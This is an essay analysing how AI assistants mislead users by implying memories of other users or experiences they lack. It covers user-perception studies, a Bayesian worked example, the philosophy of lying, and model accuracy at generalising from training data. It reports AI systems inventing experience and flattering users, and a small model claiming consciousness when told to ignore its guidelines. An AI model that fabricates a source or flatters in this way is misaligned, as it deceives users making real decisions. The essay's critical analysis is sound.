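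Other evidence points the other way. Several people in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), a study of what users disclose to chatbots, believed that they each had a personalised model. Someone who believes this has less reason to suppose that the model talks to anyone else. And few people seem to act as though a chatbot remembers them when it doesn't. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 for requests that assumed an ability the assistant lacked. The assistant had no user accounts and no memory of earlier chats. After automatic screening, the researchers read the 754 most promising conversations and found only eight in which the user assumed that it could recall an earlier one, compared with 221 in which the user assumed that it could read a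 web page. These users may have had little reason to mention an earlier chat, and the screening may have missed some who did.

A minority of people seem to hold beliefs that make the nurse's sentence credible, and many others seem to have no settled view that would lead them to reject it. Most of these studies predate the wide use of per-user memory, which has probably made the claim easier to believe. For example, a nurse whose assistant correctly reminds her in March of what she said in November has seen it remember something. None of the studies tested how people interpret the sentence itself. Showing it to people and asking what they take it to mean would be inexpensive and would settle more than reasoning from their general beliefs.

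### The objection that nobody takes it literally

Perhaps "I've seen this go wrong" is only a figure of speech. People write "I've seen it argued that" about things they have read, and a shop deceives nobody by writing "We love hearing from you" on its website. On this view, users automatically discount an assistant's talk of experience, just as they discount the shop's message.

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) showed people 880 short exchanges and asked whether a machine could truthfully give each reply. The raters judged about half of the lines from a commonly used set of fictional personas to be impossible for a machine, along with about a third of the replies from Blender, a chatbot of the time. So people can recognize that a machine could not truthfully say such lines when a survey asks them to check. It is less clear whether they do so in the middle of a conversation about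 their job, and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to people who are chatting.

People also seem to discount some kinds of claim much more than others. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, asked 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI to rate language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Physiological capacities, such as feeling tired, averaged 1.12 and emotional ones averaged 1.75, but cognitive ones, a group that included "remembering things", averaged 4.60.

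That suggests the objection works for an assistant that says it cried at a film or wore a blue blazer, but not for one that says it has heard from a lot of nurses. People think these systems can remember, and within a single chat they are right. The researchers averaged the whole cognitive group, so the figure for remembering alone could be higher or lower. A brief explanation of the technology may not help much either. Some participants first watched a video of under five minutes on how a model predicts the next word, and it had no clear effect on which capacities they attributed to the models.

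If every listener ignored the words "who tell me this", as the objection assumes, the assistant would lose nothing by leaving them out.

### What the source is worth

A hypothetical listener starts with an open mind about whether people who leave jobs like hers end up glad. Statisticians can represent her view as a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, as if she already knew of *a* people who were glad and *b* who were sorry. Her best estimate of the share who are glad is *a*/(*a* + *b*). She starts at Beta(2, 2), so her initial estimate is 2/4, or 50%. When she learns of new cases, she adds the glad ones to *a* and the sorry ones to *b*.

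She then reads the assistant's sentence, which contains no figures, so she has to supply them. Suppose she takes it to mean that about 200 users told the assistant about such a plan and 140 of them were glad afterwards. Her view becomes Beta(142, 62), and her estimate rises to 142/204, or about 70%.

If the assistant had written "People who write about leaving jobs like yours often describe relief," she might reason that people who write about resigning differ from those who don't, and give the sentence only as much weight as ten cases, seven of them glad. Her estimate would then be 9/14, or about 64%. If no evidence supports the sentence, she should stay at 50%.

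The difference in how sure she becomes is much larger than the seemingly small gap between 70% and 64%, and it shows up when she learns something new. Suppose a colleague then tells her about ten nurses who left the same ward, only three of whom were glad.

| How she takes the assistant's sentence | Her estimate | Chance, in her view, that fewer than half are glad | Her estimate after hearing about the ten nurses |
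|---|---|---|---|
| 200 users, 140 of them glad | 142/204, about 70% | Less than one in a million | 145/214, about 68% |
| Worth ten cases, seven of them glad | 9/14, about 64% | About 13% | 12/24, or 50% |
| No evidence behind it | 2/4, or 50% | 50% | 5/14, about 36% |

Because she counts the 200 imaginary users as evidence, she hardly reacts to the only real cases she has. Without the imaginary users, the colleague's report would have given her good reason to wait. This would be true even if 70% happened to be the correct figure for the whole population, because she would have no grounds for being so sure of it.

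Being somewhat sceptical only partly protects her. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that the assistant has those 200 outcomes, and would stay at 50% if it doesn't, her estimate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50%, or 54%. That is four points higher than before, even though the sentence gave her no evidence.

The figures are invented, and real people don't update so neatly. But experiments suggest that listeners take a speaker's access to the facts into account when they know about it. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes work by Goodman and Stuhlmüller on the word "some". If a friend tells you that John ate some of the pizza, you will probably conclude that he left some. You should be less confident if you know that your friend saw only a plate of crumbs and never looked in the box. People's judgements shifted in this way in the experiments.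 The nurse can't make the same adjustment, because the assistant has spoken to her as though it remembers other users.

How much the source matters also depends on what else the listener can check. If an assistant writes "I've seen this error before, you're missing a bracket on line 12", the programmer can add the bracket, run the code, and find out within seconds whether the assistant was right. The source matters more to the nurse, who can't test a resignation first.

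### The pull of "people like you"

A sentence about what most people do can also influence someone without giving them much evidence. Psychologists call this social proof. In *A Room with a Viewpoint* (2008), Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius left cards in hotel bathrooms asking guests to reuse their towels. Of the guests whose card appealed to the environment, 35.1% did so, compared with 44.1% of those whose card said that most other guests reused theirs. In a second experiment, the highest rate, 49.3%, came from a card about guests who had stayed in the same room. What previous guests did in that room is no better evidence for reusing a towel than what guests did in other rooms, so people seem to have responded to how close the comparison was to their own situation.

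Not every study finds this effect. Bohner and Schlüter (2014) repeated the experiment in two German hotels and found that cards about other guests worked no better than the environmental appeal. Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016) later pooled seven such studies and concluded that together they supported an effect. Reusing towels is also very different from making career decisions, and nobody in these hotels was talking to a machine. Still, "most people who tell me this" refers to people who brought the same problem to the same adviser, which is about the closest comparison group an assistant could offer. If social proof works in this setting at all, this wording should make it work well.

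### Lying, misleading and not caring

People who catch an assistant in an invented experience often say that it lied. The philosopher Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), defines lying more narrowly. Leaving aside slips of the tongue, metaphor, exaggeration and irony, a speaker lies by saying something they believe to be false in a setting where they are vouching for its truth. Someone can mislead without lying. In one of Saul's examples, a dying woman asks whether her son is well. The person at her bedside saw him happy and healthy the day before, but knows that he has since been killed, and answers that he was fine yesterday. The answer is true, but the woman dies believing that her son is well. Saul argues that choosing to mislead in this way is not in general morally better than lying.

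Assistants' replies include both false statements and statements that may be true but still mislead. "Most people who tell me this end up glad they left" is false, and a human careers adviser would be lying if she said it knowing that nobody had ever told her this. "This comes up a lot" might be true, since people often write about resigning, but it misleads a listener who takes it to mean that it comes up in the assistant's other conversations.

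Whether the assistant is lying depends on whether it believes the sentence is false, and people disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. It is easier to establish that the assistant is misleading someone because, unlike lying, this can happen by accident. People often mislead each other this way, for example by giving directions to a café that closed last month.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another possibility in *On Bullshit* (2005). A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever will make the right impression, without caring whether it's true. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that the second description fits language models well. Suppose a model with no access to shipping records is asked when a parcel will arrive, and replies that it should come within three to five business days. On DeVilling's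 account, the model isn't hiding anything. Its developer trained it on ratings from people who preferred confident, complete answers, so it gives such answers whether or not it has evidence for them.

Despite the title, DeVilling's polite liar is indifferent to the truth rather than lying. Indifference seems to be the better description of how the assistant came to give the nurse its sentence, because nothing suggests that the model checked for a record of other nurses, found none and decided to hide the fact. DeVilling probably overstates the case in claiming that none of the ratings encode truth, since a rater who notices a false statement can mark it down. A more basic limitation is that a model indifferent to truth would still produce many true sentences, so its indifference doesn't show whether a particular sentence is misleading. Whether this one misled the nurse depends on what she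 took from it and what was in the assistant's context.

### Whether only the company can deceive

Some critics think it is a mistake to accuse an assistant of anything. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, writes that current AI systems "can neither lie nor con". A liar must know the truth and deliberately depart from it, and a con artist must know who they are and pretend to be someone else. Rehak holds that AI systems are purely formal processes without motives or any model of another mind, so they can't manipulate people or even talk nonsense carelessly. Rehak concludes that complaints belong with the organisations that deploy these systems, which do have interests and may know the truth.

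California law has a similar rule. *Mirages* (2023), a paper on human-like language in dialogue systems, cites it as a rule against bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence an election. The statute itself forbids a person to use a bot with the intent to mislead in that way, so the duty falls on whoever runs the bot. It would not apply to the nurse's case, since she knows she is talking to software.

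Rehak's view has a practical advantage, because blaming the model can let the company avoid responsibility. But one can accept everything Rehak says about machines and still ask whether the sentence misleads the person who reads it. A road sign turned the wrong way misleads drivers even though it has no intentions, and drivers complain to the council about it. DeVilling similarly assesses a model's output as a claim to knowledge, without assuming that there is a mind behind it. If the company knows that the sentence misleads readers and leaves it in place, they have grounds to complain about the company.

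Judging a statement by its effect on listeners needs a limit, or any misunderstanding would count against the assistant. All 19 people whose chats Moore and colleagues studied had formed mistaken beliefs about the chatbot's sentience, and one wrote of waking chatbots up as "the literal god of realness". An assistant can't choose every word with that reader in mind, so the argument refers to an ordinary listener. But a small share of listeners can be a lot of people. If one reader in fifty took such a sentence literally, sending it to a million readers would mislead 20,000 of them.

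People can be misled without feeling deceived, so counting only those who feel deceived is not enough. *Patient Perceptions of Chatbot Supervision in Health Care Settings* reports a survey of 617 people who had used an unsupervised health chatbot. Of these, 209 misidentified the type of chatbot, and only 24 of those 209 felt tricked when they learned that nobody had been supervising it. The others had still been wrong about whether anyone was supervising their medical conversation.

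### A test, and six sentences

The argument suggests three questions to ask about a sentence:

- Does the assistant offer it as fact, outside any story or game that the user has set up?
- Would an ordinary listener take it to mean that the assistant has a source which it in fact lacks?
- If she found out, would she have reason to believe or do something different?

The sentence is misleading if the answer to all three questions is yes. In the table, the assistant is in an ordinary chat and has no information about other users.

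| Sentence and setting | Offered as fact? | Suggests a source it lacks? | Would it matter? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people who tell me this end up glad they left", to the nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "People who write about leaving jobs like yours often describe relief", to the nurse | Yes | No | – | No |
| "I've seen this error before, you're missing a bracket on line 12", to a programmer | Yes | Yes | Hardly, since she can run the code | Barely |
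| "I have watched forty nurses leave this ward", from the narrator of a story the user asked for | No | – | – | No |
| "In thirty years I never met one who regretted it", from an assistant playing a retired ward sister, after the user has asked in earnest whether people regret leaving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm doing well, thanks", in reply to "How are you?" | Hardly | Perhaps | No | No |

The sentence about the missing bracket is false but does little harm. A developer might still want to get rid of it, since a model that invents experience when discussing brackets may well do the same when discussing jobs.

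Role-play is the hardest case to judge from the words alone. While the nurse is rehearsing a difficult conversation with a make-believe ward sister, the character's thirty years are part of a game she set up. Once she asks for her own sake whether people regret leaving, she is no longer playing, and an assistant that answers in character gives her invented evidence about a real decision. *Mirages* treats a truthful answer to "are you a human or a machine?" as the most basic level of transparency, and a sincere question about experience should get a truthful answer too. The objection to answering in character is stronger when the company has given the assistant a persona with a past, because the user never agreed to a game and may not know there is one.

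Pleasantries are acceptable because nobody relies on them. "I'm doing well, thanks" might suggest an inner life to someone who thought about it, but it gives the nurse no reason to resign or stay. If the assistant adds, "It's been a busy morning, you're the fifth nurse I've talked to about this," the tone is just as light, but she now has a reason to think something is wrong across the whole hospital.

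## Generalisations from training data

Suppose the nurse says she plans to resign before finding another job, and the assistant wants to warn her. It could write "Many people regret this" or "Many people tell me they regret this". Either sentence might make her hesitate, but the two claims need different evidence.

"Many people regret this" is true if enough people who resign that way come to regret it, regardless of who knows about them, and a researcher could check it by surveying people who have resigned. "Many people tell me they regret this" is a claim about what people have said to this particular speaker. No survey could confirm that, so somebody would have to look at the assistant's logs.

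"Many people tell me they regret resigning" and "many people regret resigning" can each be true without the other. A debt adviser could truthfully say the first even if regret is rare, because people who resigned and are doing well don't ring a debt helpline. Regret could also be widespread without anybody having mentioned it to an assistant. So an assistant that knows regret is common still has no grounds for adding "tell me".

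### Knowing something without knowing how

An assistant's grounds for the plain version come mostly from training, which changes the weights a little with each batch of text. In its simplest form, the change is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, L is the prediction error on that batch, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After a million steps, the weights equal their starting values plus the sum of a million small changes. Someone who knows only the total of a shopping bill can't work out what was in the basket, and a model is in roughly that position with most of its training text.

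People also know many things without knowing where they learned them. The nurse may know that grapefruit juice interferes with some statins, but have no idea whether she learned this from a lecture, a leaflet or a colleague. Philosophers ask what could still justify her belief, and call this the problem of forgotten evidence. *Forget and Forgive* (2015) summarises Gilbert Harman's 1986 argument that people can't be expected to keep track of all their evidence, because doing so would clutter their minds.

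The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes two main accounts of when a belief held in memory is justified. Reliabilists, most famously Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process formed and kept it. Internalists hold that justification depends only on a person's mental life, and many of them say that seeming to remember something is itself a reason to believe it. The internalist account is hard to apply to a language model, since people disagree about whether it has a mental life. Researchers can apply the reliabilist account just by measuring the model's track record.

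Forgetting where a claim came from can also hide a reason to doubt it. If the nurse heard about grapefruit from a colleague who was often wrong, but has forgotten who told her, she no longer knows to discount the claim. A model may likewise have learned a claim from an advert or a widely repeated joke without retaining any sign that the source was poor.

The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes remembering that something happened from remembering the event. If you tell a friend about an event you witnessed, she can remember that it took place, but she can't remember the event, because she wasn't there. An assistant that has learned about regret from other people's writing is in the friend's position, but when it writes "people tell me", it talks as though it had been the witness.

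Psychologists study this kind of mistake in people. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) describes a framework for how people decide where a memory came from. *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024) explains that recognising information is easier than identifying its source, so people can be sure of a fact and wrong about who told them. When they can't recall the source, they often guess. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. People can also wrongly guess that they experienced an event themselves. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* mentions witnesses who "remember" experiencing something that somebody else had told them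 about.

"Many people tell me" is a plausible source for advice about resigning, since a careers adviser would learn from what people tell them. But the research on people doesn't show that models go wrong by the same process. An important difference is that the nurse who wrongly credits a lecture has at least been to lectures, while the assistant has no record of the kind of encounter it claims.

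### How accurate the generalisations are

Models have predicted some patterns very accurately. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.5's estimates with 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various acts were in various settings, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each of 555 combinations of act and setting. Overall, its estimates were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. Three later models beat between 96% and 98.7% of the participants.

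This is less remarkable than it sounds, because one person's opinion is a poor guide to the average, and the participants were giving their own ratings rather than trying to guess it. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, made a harder comparison. They calculated how many randomly chosen people a pollster would need to ask to get an estimate as accurate as the model's. If V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the model's mean squared error, the model is worth

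r = V/G

respondents. The researchers gave sixteen models 961 questions from seven survey programmes and asked what percentage of the population would choose each answer. The models could not search the web. They were worth between 6 and 23 respondents, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top. On 250 questions from polls taken in October and early November 2026, after the developers had trained all the models, the range was 7 to 49. Those polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better.

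On a yes-or-no question that splits people 60 to 40, a random sample of 23 respondents would typically miss the true share by about 10 percentage points. The best model's errors were very uneven, with the worst tenth of questions accounting for half of its squared error. If every question split people 60 to 40, the model's typical error would be about 8 points on nine questions out of ten and about 23 points on the tenth.

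A listener can therefore reasonably give an assistant's generalisation the weight of about ten cases, at least when the subject resembles an opinion poll. How people feel a year after resigning from a hospital ward is not much like a poll question. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on narrower questions, using 178 averages from data on health, pay and company finance. Many concerned small groups, such as American adults with diabetes who also take medication for depression. The models' estimates were worth about five cases and tended to be too high. Their stated confidence was only a weak guide to their accuracy, so a user could not have learned much from "I'm fairly sure". Newer models have overtaken all six, but people who ask for advice usually belong to a small group of this kind.

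Accuracy also depends on the behaviour. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, asked models directly what share of a population did various things. The average error was about 2.5 percentage points for life events, 12 for the use of different media and 16 for political activity on social media. The error for life events was low partly because the events were rare. Only 3.7% of the people surveyed had married and 2.5% had had a child, so any low guess would have been close.

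An error of 8 or 10 points rarely makes a claim about "many people" false, but it can easily make one about "most people" false when opinion is divided. Some evidence also suggests that models exaggerate agreement. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of survey and experimental data, scoring them on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming the answers are spread evenly and 100 is perfect. The best model scored 40.8. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved estimates where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were split.

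Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found an extreme version of this in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They asked it to answer 84 political questions as a member of each of 20 demographic groups, repeating each question twenty times. It often gave the same answer every time, although real members of the group disagreed. When the researchers asked for percentages instead, the answers were closer to the real spread of opinion in 77% of cases, but were still less accurate for conservatives than for moderates. An assistant that pictures a typical person and reports what that person would do may therefore say "most" or even "everyone" when the evidence supports only "some".

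Models have similar trouble with differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) examined 382 real differences between a group's answers and the national figure. In 14% to 20% of cases, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 gave the group exactly the national figure. When their figure differed from the national one, it differed in the right direction 87% to 88% of the time.

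Differences between countries are harder for models to estimate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 everyday situations by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the ratings. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33.

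When the researchers then left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own picture of the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second. So when an assistant tells a nurse in Manila what "people" find rude, it may be describing its picture of Americans. Naming the group would help her notice the problem.

Asking another assistant is a poor way to check an assistant's answer. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Averaging all sixteen models barely helped, since the result was as informative as about 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone.

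### Whose experience the text records

A model learns from what people write, and most people write very little in public. Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024) reports that the most active quarter of American adults on TikTok produced 98% of the public videos from American adults. Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* describes an older survey in which people with moderate views were more reluctant to post about political and social issues. A model also learns from the amount of text, not the number of people who wrote it, so somebody who writes a hundred posts about a terrible employer can affect the model more than a hundred contented colleagues who write nothing.

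A small calculation shows how far this can distort a generalisation. Suppose that a share p of the people who resign regret it, and that they are k times as likely to write about it as people who are glad. If each writer posts once, the share of posts that express regret is

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If 20% regret it and are three times as likely to write as those who don't, p is 0.2 and k is 3, and regret makes up 0.6/1.4, or about 43%, of the posts. A model that had learned the posts perfectly would overestimate regret by a factor of about two. The bias would run the other way if people who were glad wrote more, perhaps because regret is embarrassing. Models also learn from surveys, which correct some of this bias, but few surveys cover questions as specific as the nurse's.

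People make the same mistake when they judge social media users by their posts. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found this in three studies with 1,090 participants, in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. Hedrih (2026), in *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online*, reports that participants thought 43% of Reddit users posted severely toxic comments and 47% of Facebook users shared false news, but only 3% to 8.5% of users produce such content.

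Mistaken beliefs like these then end up in what people write. A large majority of people worldwide would give up some of their income for action on climate change, yet people think that only 43% would, according to *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026). A model trained on a lot of text claiming that other people are selfish could report that belief as fact.

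The people who use an assistant are a different group again. Someone who asks about resigning is usually still undecided. Those who resigned years ago and never think about it have no reason to ask, though some may have written about it at the time. "People who write about leaving jobs like yours" is more accurate than "people who leave jobs like yours" because it describes the group the model learned about. It also lets the nurse consider how typical those people are.

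### Common questions, common mistakes and compliments

A sentence can suggest an encounter without containing the word "me". "People often ask whether they have to work their full notice" is probably true, but, like "This comes up a lot", it may lead the nurse to assume that people ask the assistant. "Many people aren't sure whether they have to work their full notice" offers the same reassurance and doesn't depend on anyone having asked.

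Changing the sentence to "This is a common question on nursing forums" would be a mistake, even though it sounds more careful. Unless the assistant has searched those forums, it may have guessed the most likely source. "People who write about this" is safer because most of what a model knows about people came from writing.

"A common mistake is to resign before you have the new contract" raises fewer problems. Textbooks and manuals often use the phrase "a common mistake", and readers don't take it to mean that the author met the people who made it. The assistant might be wrong about how common the mistake is, but the nurse can still use the advice because it depends on what could happen to her without a contract, not on how many others have gone without one. If the frequency matters, as when someone asks how likely a side effect is, the assistant should give a figure with its source or admit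 that it doesn't have one.

"Most people miss this" is more troublesome, because assistants can use it as a compliment. Suppose the nurse points out that she would lose a bonus by leaving in March, and the assistant replies, "Good catch, most people miss that." The assistant would need evidence of how many people in her position overlook the bonus, and such evidence is unlikely to exist. The remark flatters her by ranking her above other people, and it may make her trust her judgement too much when she reads the next clause.

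In one case from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), someone who wanted praise for their writing eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an excessively flattering answer. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, declined because it didn't have enough information. This is a single example, and the researchers were studying flattery rather than claims about other people, but it would also be appropriate for an assistant to decline for that reason when asked how many people miss something.

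### Citing a study of an assistant's users

An assistant can use the same study to make true statements about its users. Anthropic took a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier found that roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of those conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

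If Claude finds this study in a web search, it can tell the nurse that, in the study's sample, about a quarter of the people who asked it for personal guidance were asking about work. If the study was in its training data, Claude could also know it without searching, but would be more likely to get a number wrong. Either way, it should name the study. "I get a lot of questions about careers" is based on a real finding, but presents a published count as something Claude remembers. The nurse couldn't look up the count, and wouldn't learn that it covers only two months and only Claude's users, who, as Anthropic points out, are not representative of the population.

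An assistant that names a source should still say only what the source supports. "A quarter of Claude's users ask about their careers" would be wrong, because the 26% is a share of the 6%, or about 1.5% of the conversations. The study also doesn't support "most people who ask Claude about resigning end up glad". The researchers had only the transcripts, so they couldn't see what people did afterwards, and they suggest follow-up interviews to find out.

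### Eight rewrites

An assistant should name its source when the source matters. When it has none, it can usually give the advice without implying one. It doesn't need to add "As an AI, I don't have personal experience", because without the false claim there is nothing to disclaim. The disclaimer is also irrelevant to, for example, a nurse's question about her job.

Most of the rewrites below don't mention other people. The original sentences used them as a reason to accept advice, and the rewrites instead give a reason the reader can judge for herself.

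| Misleading sentence | Honest rewrite |
|---|---|
| "Most people who tell me this end up glad they left." | "People who write about leaving a job that wore them out often describe relief, along with worries about money." |
| "I've seen people resign on a verbal offer and lose both jobs." | "A verbal offer can fall through and leave you with neither job, so wait for the written contract before you resign." |
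| "My users usually prefer the second version of the letter." | "I'd send the second version, because it's shorter and gives your leaving date in the first line." |
| "I get asked this all the time, so don't be embarrassed." | "There's nothing embarrassing about asking. Your contract should state your notice period." |
| "Good catch, most people miss that." | "That matters, because leaving in March would cost you the bonus." |
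| "In my experience, managers take it better in person." | "Tell your manager in person before you send the letter, so that she can ask questions and doesn't hear it from someone else." |
| "When I made this soup, the yoghurt split." | "Yoghurt can split if the soup boils, so take the pan off the heat before you stir it in." |
| "Lots of people come to me about their careers." | "In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, careers came up in about a quarter of the conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance." |

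The first rewrite is less comforting than the original. If the nurse wants to hear from someone who has been through it, the assistant could suggest that she ring a colleague who has already left the ward.

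## What the word "I" refers to

The nurse's AI assistant could have told her, "I talk with many people about leaving their jobs." The sentence is reasonably defensible even though the assistant remembers none of those people. "I" refers to the speaker, which is the model, and the same model has many conversations about jobs every day. So the sentence is true, as it would be if a careers adviser with a very poor memory said it.

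The first step follows a standard rule, usually credited to the philosopher David Kaplan. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (2025), a study of how language models interpret words like "I" and "here", explains that "I" refers to the author of the utterance. If Mary says "I was born here" in New York, she means that Mary was born in New York. But the rule doesn't settle who the author is when an assistant says "I". There are at least five candidates: the conversation, the weights, the deployed product, the character that the model plays, and the company.

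### Five candidates

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we are talking to something close to the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise his reasons for rejecting the model itself as the answer. A model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation the way a running copy does, and it behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one machine may serve many users at once, and successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California.

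Chalmers settles on what he calls a thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a thread as a series of running model copies, where each new one receives the conversation so far as its context. A thread can therefore survive a change of machine, or even of model, partway through. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* reports that he compares a thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which computers around the world jointly maintain.

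If "I" refers to the thread, the defence fails, because the thread talking to the nurse began with her first message and has never talked to anyone else. But when she returns in March, an assistant with per-user memory might write, "In November you told me you were thinking of resigning." Most people would call that true, yet a strict reading of Chalmers's definition makes it false, because the new thread has received only a note from the old one. So "I", at least as people ordinarily use it, can't always refer to a single thread.

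Some philosophers doubt that even one conversation has a lasting speaker. Beckmann and Butlin report Jonathan Birch's view that such a speaker is an illusion, since only the transcript and the weights connect one step with the next. They reply that a model also reuses intermediate results from earlier tokens. To test this, they took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a mystical character, and altered the stored results for its earlier replies without changing the text. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The answers always described a "ghost in the machine" when the stored results were unaltered and a "language model" when they were altered. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that more than the transcript carries over. However, none of these connections leads to another user's conversation, so they don't help in the case of the nurse's assistant.

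Murray Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, is more accommodating. He lists several candidates, including the model, the running process and the single conversation, and argues that speakers can slip between them. If an assistant writes that talking to a user will help it improve, "I" must refer to something larger than the conversation, because any improvement would come later. If a user objects that it said something different in another window, the assistant might reasonably deny it, and then "I" covers only this conversation. (Shanahan sets aside products with memory across chats, where such a denial could be false.)

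Shanahan's view is compatible with the defence, but he also notes that the copies of a real model that serve different users have no access to each other's memories. In the film *Her*, by contrast, the AI Samantha tells the protagonist that she is having 8,316 other conversations and is in love with hundreds of other people. She can do so because the film treats her as one connected system.

The character is also distinct from the weights. *The Pando Problem* points out that the weights behind Claude could also support a sneaky character called "Fraud". Shanahan compares the model to an actor improvising a part, and *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that, to the extent a model has a self, that self is the Assistant character that later training mainly shapes. Recognising the character in a reply doesn't identify what produced it. Loi (2026) observes in *This Is So Claude!*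 that a human parody or another model can sound like Claude, and that Claude can sound like somebody else when instructed to.

A character talks with many people the way Father Christmas does every December. Any of the men playing him can tell a child, "I talk to thousands of children." But if one of them tells a toy buyer, "I've noticed that fewer children want trains this year," he is relying on what the children in his own shop told him.

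The last possibility is the company, but people rarely take an assistant's "I" to mean that. The company is a more natural reading of "we", as when a bank's assistant writes, "We've had a lot of calls about the new app." The bank may well have included that information in the assistant's instructions.

The table lists four sentences tested in an ordinary chat with no information about other users. In this scenario, another nurse did confide in the same assistant last week. "By luck" means the event happened but the assistant has no record of it.

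| What "I" names | "I talk with many people about leaving their jobs" | "A nurse told me the same thing last week" | "I've noticed that many people regret resigning" | "I once left a job like yours" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This conversation | False | False | False | False |
| The weights | True, if running them counts as talking | True by luck | False, because chats don't change them | False |
| The deployed product | True | True by luck | False, unless its software looks for such patterns | False |
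| The character | True, as for Father Christmas | True by luck | False | True only in a story |
| The company | Loosely true | Loosely true, by luck | True if its staff have studied this | False |

Whether "I talk with many people" is true depends on what "I" refers to, but the referent matters much less for "I've noticed". Even where the company's staff have studied the question and noticed a pattern, the assistant in this chat doesn't know what they found.

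### Taking part and having access

The defence takes "I" to mean something broad enough to have taken part in many conversations. But having taken part in them doesn't give the assistant access to them now, and a broader meaning of "I" adds nothing to its context. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's underlying model keeps no state between runs, so any lasting identity has to be rebuilt from external records.

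"I talk with many people about leaving their jobs" claims only that the assistant takes part in such conversations. An assistant can have grounds for saying this without remembering anybody, because it may know that it is widely used and that people often ask chatbots about work. If the nurse asks whether she is the only person who discusses her job with a chatbot, the sentence is a fair answer. If the assistant offers it as a reason to follow its advice, she will probably infer that it has learned from those people, so the sentence misleads her even if it is true.

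"I've noticed that many people regret resigning" also reports an observation. It could refer to a pattern the model noticed in its training text, much as a person notices things while reading. That meaning would be acceptable if the assistant made it clear, for example by writing "In what people write about resigning, regret comes up often." Otherwise, especially after "I talk with many people", the nurse will assume that the observation came from the assistant's users.

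Kristina Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes two conditions for treating a model's report about itself as evidence. The reference condition requires "I" to refer to the system that produced the report. The causation condition requires the reported state to have helped cause the report. A recording of someone saying that it's raining isn't evidence about today's weather, however honest the speaker was, because today's weather didn't cause the words.

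Šekrst was mainly interested in claims about consciousness, and tested small models whose developers had published their training stages. One was a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with details such as birdsong and a walk by a river. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 attempts when she asked directly, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when she told it to ignore its guidelines. It referred to itself as an AI in 33.8% of replies, which fell to 5.2% when she removed the formatting that marks an assistant's turn.

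She concludes that the context largely determines what this model's "I" refers to. That fits the proposal that "I" refers to a character, since the formatting seems to prompt the model to play one. Current assistants are far larger and have had much more training in a consistent character, so the diary result doesn't show that one of them would invent a riverside walk.

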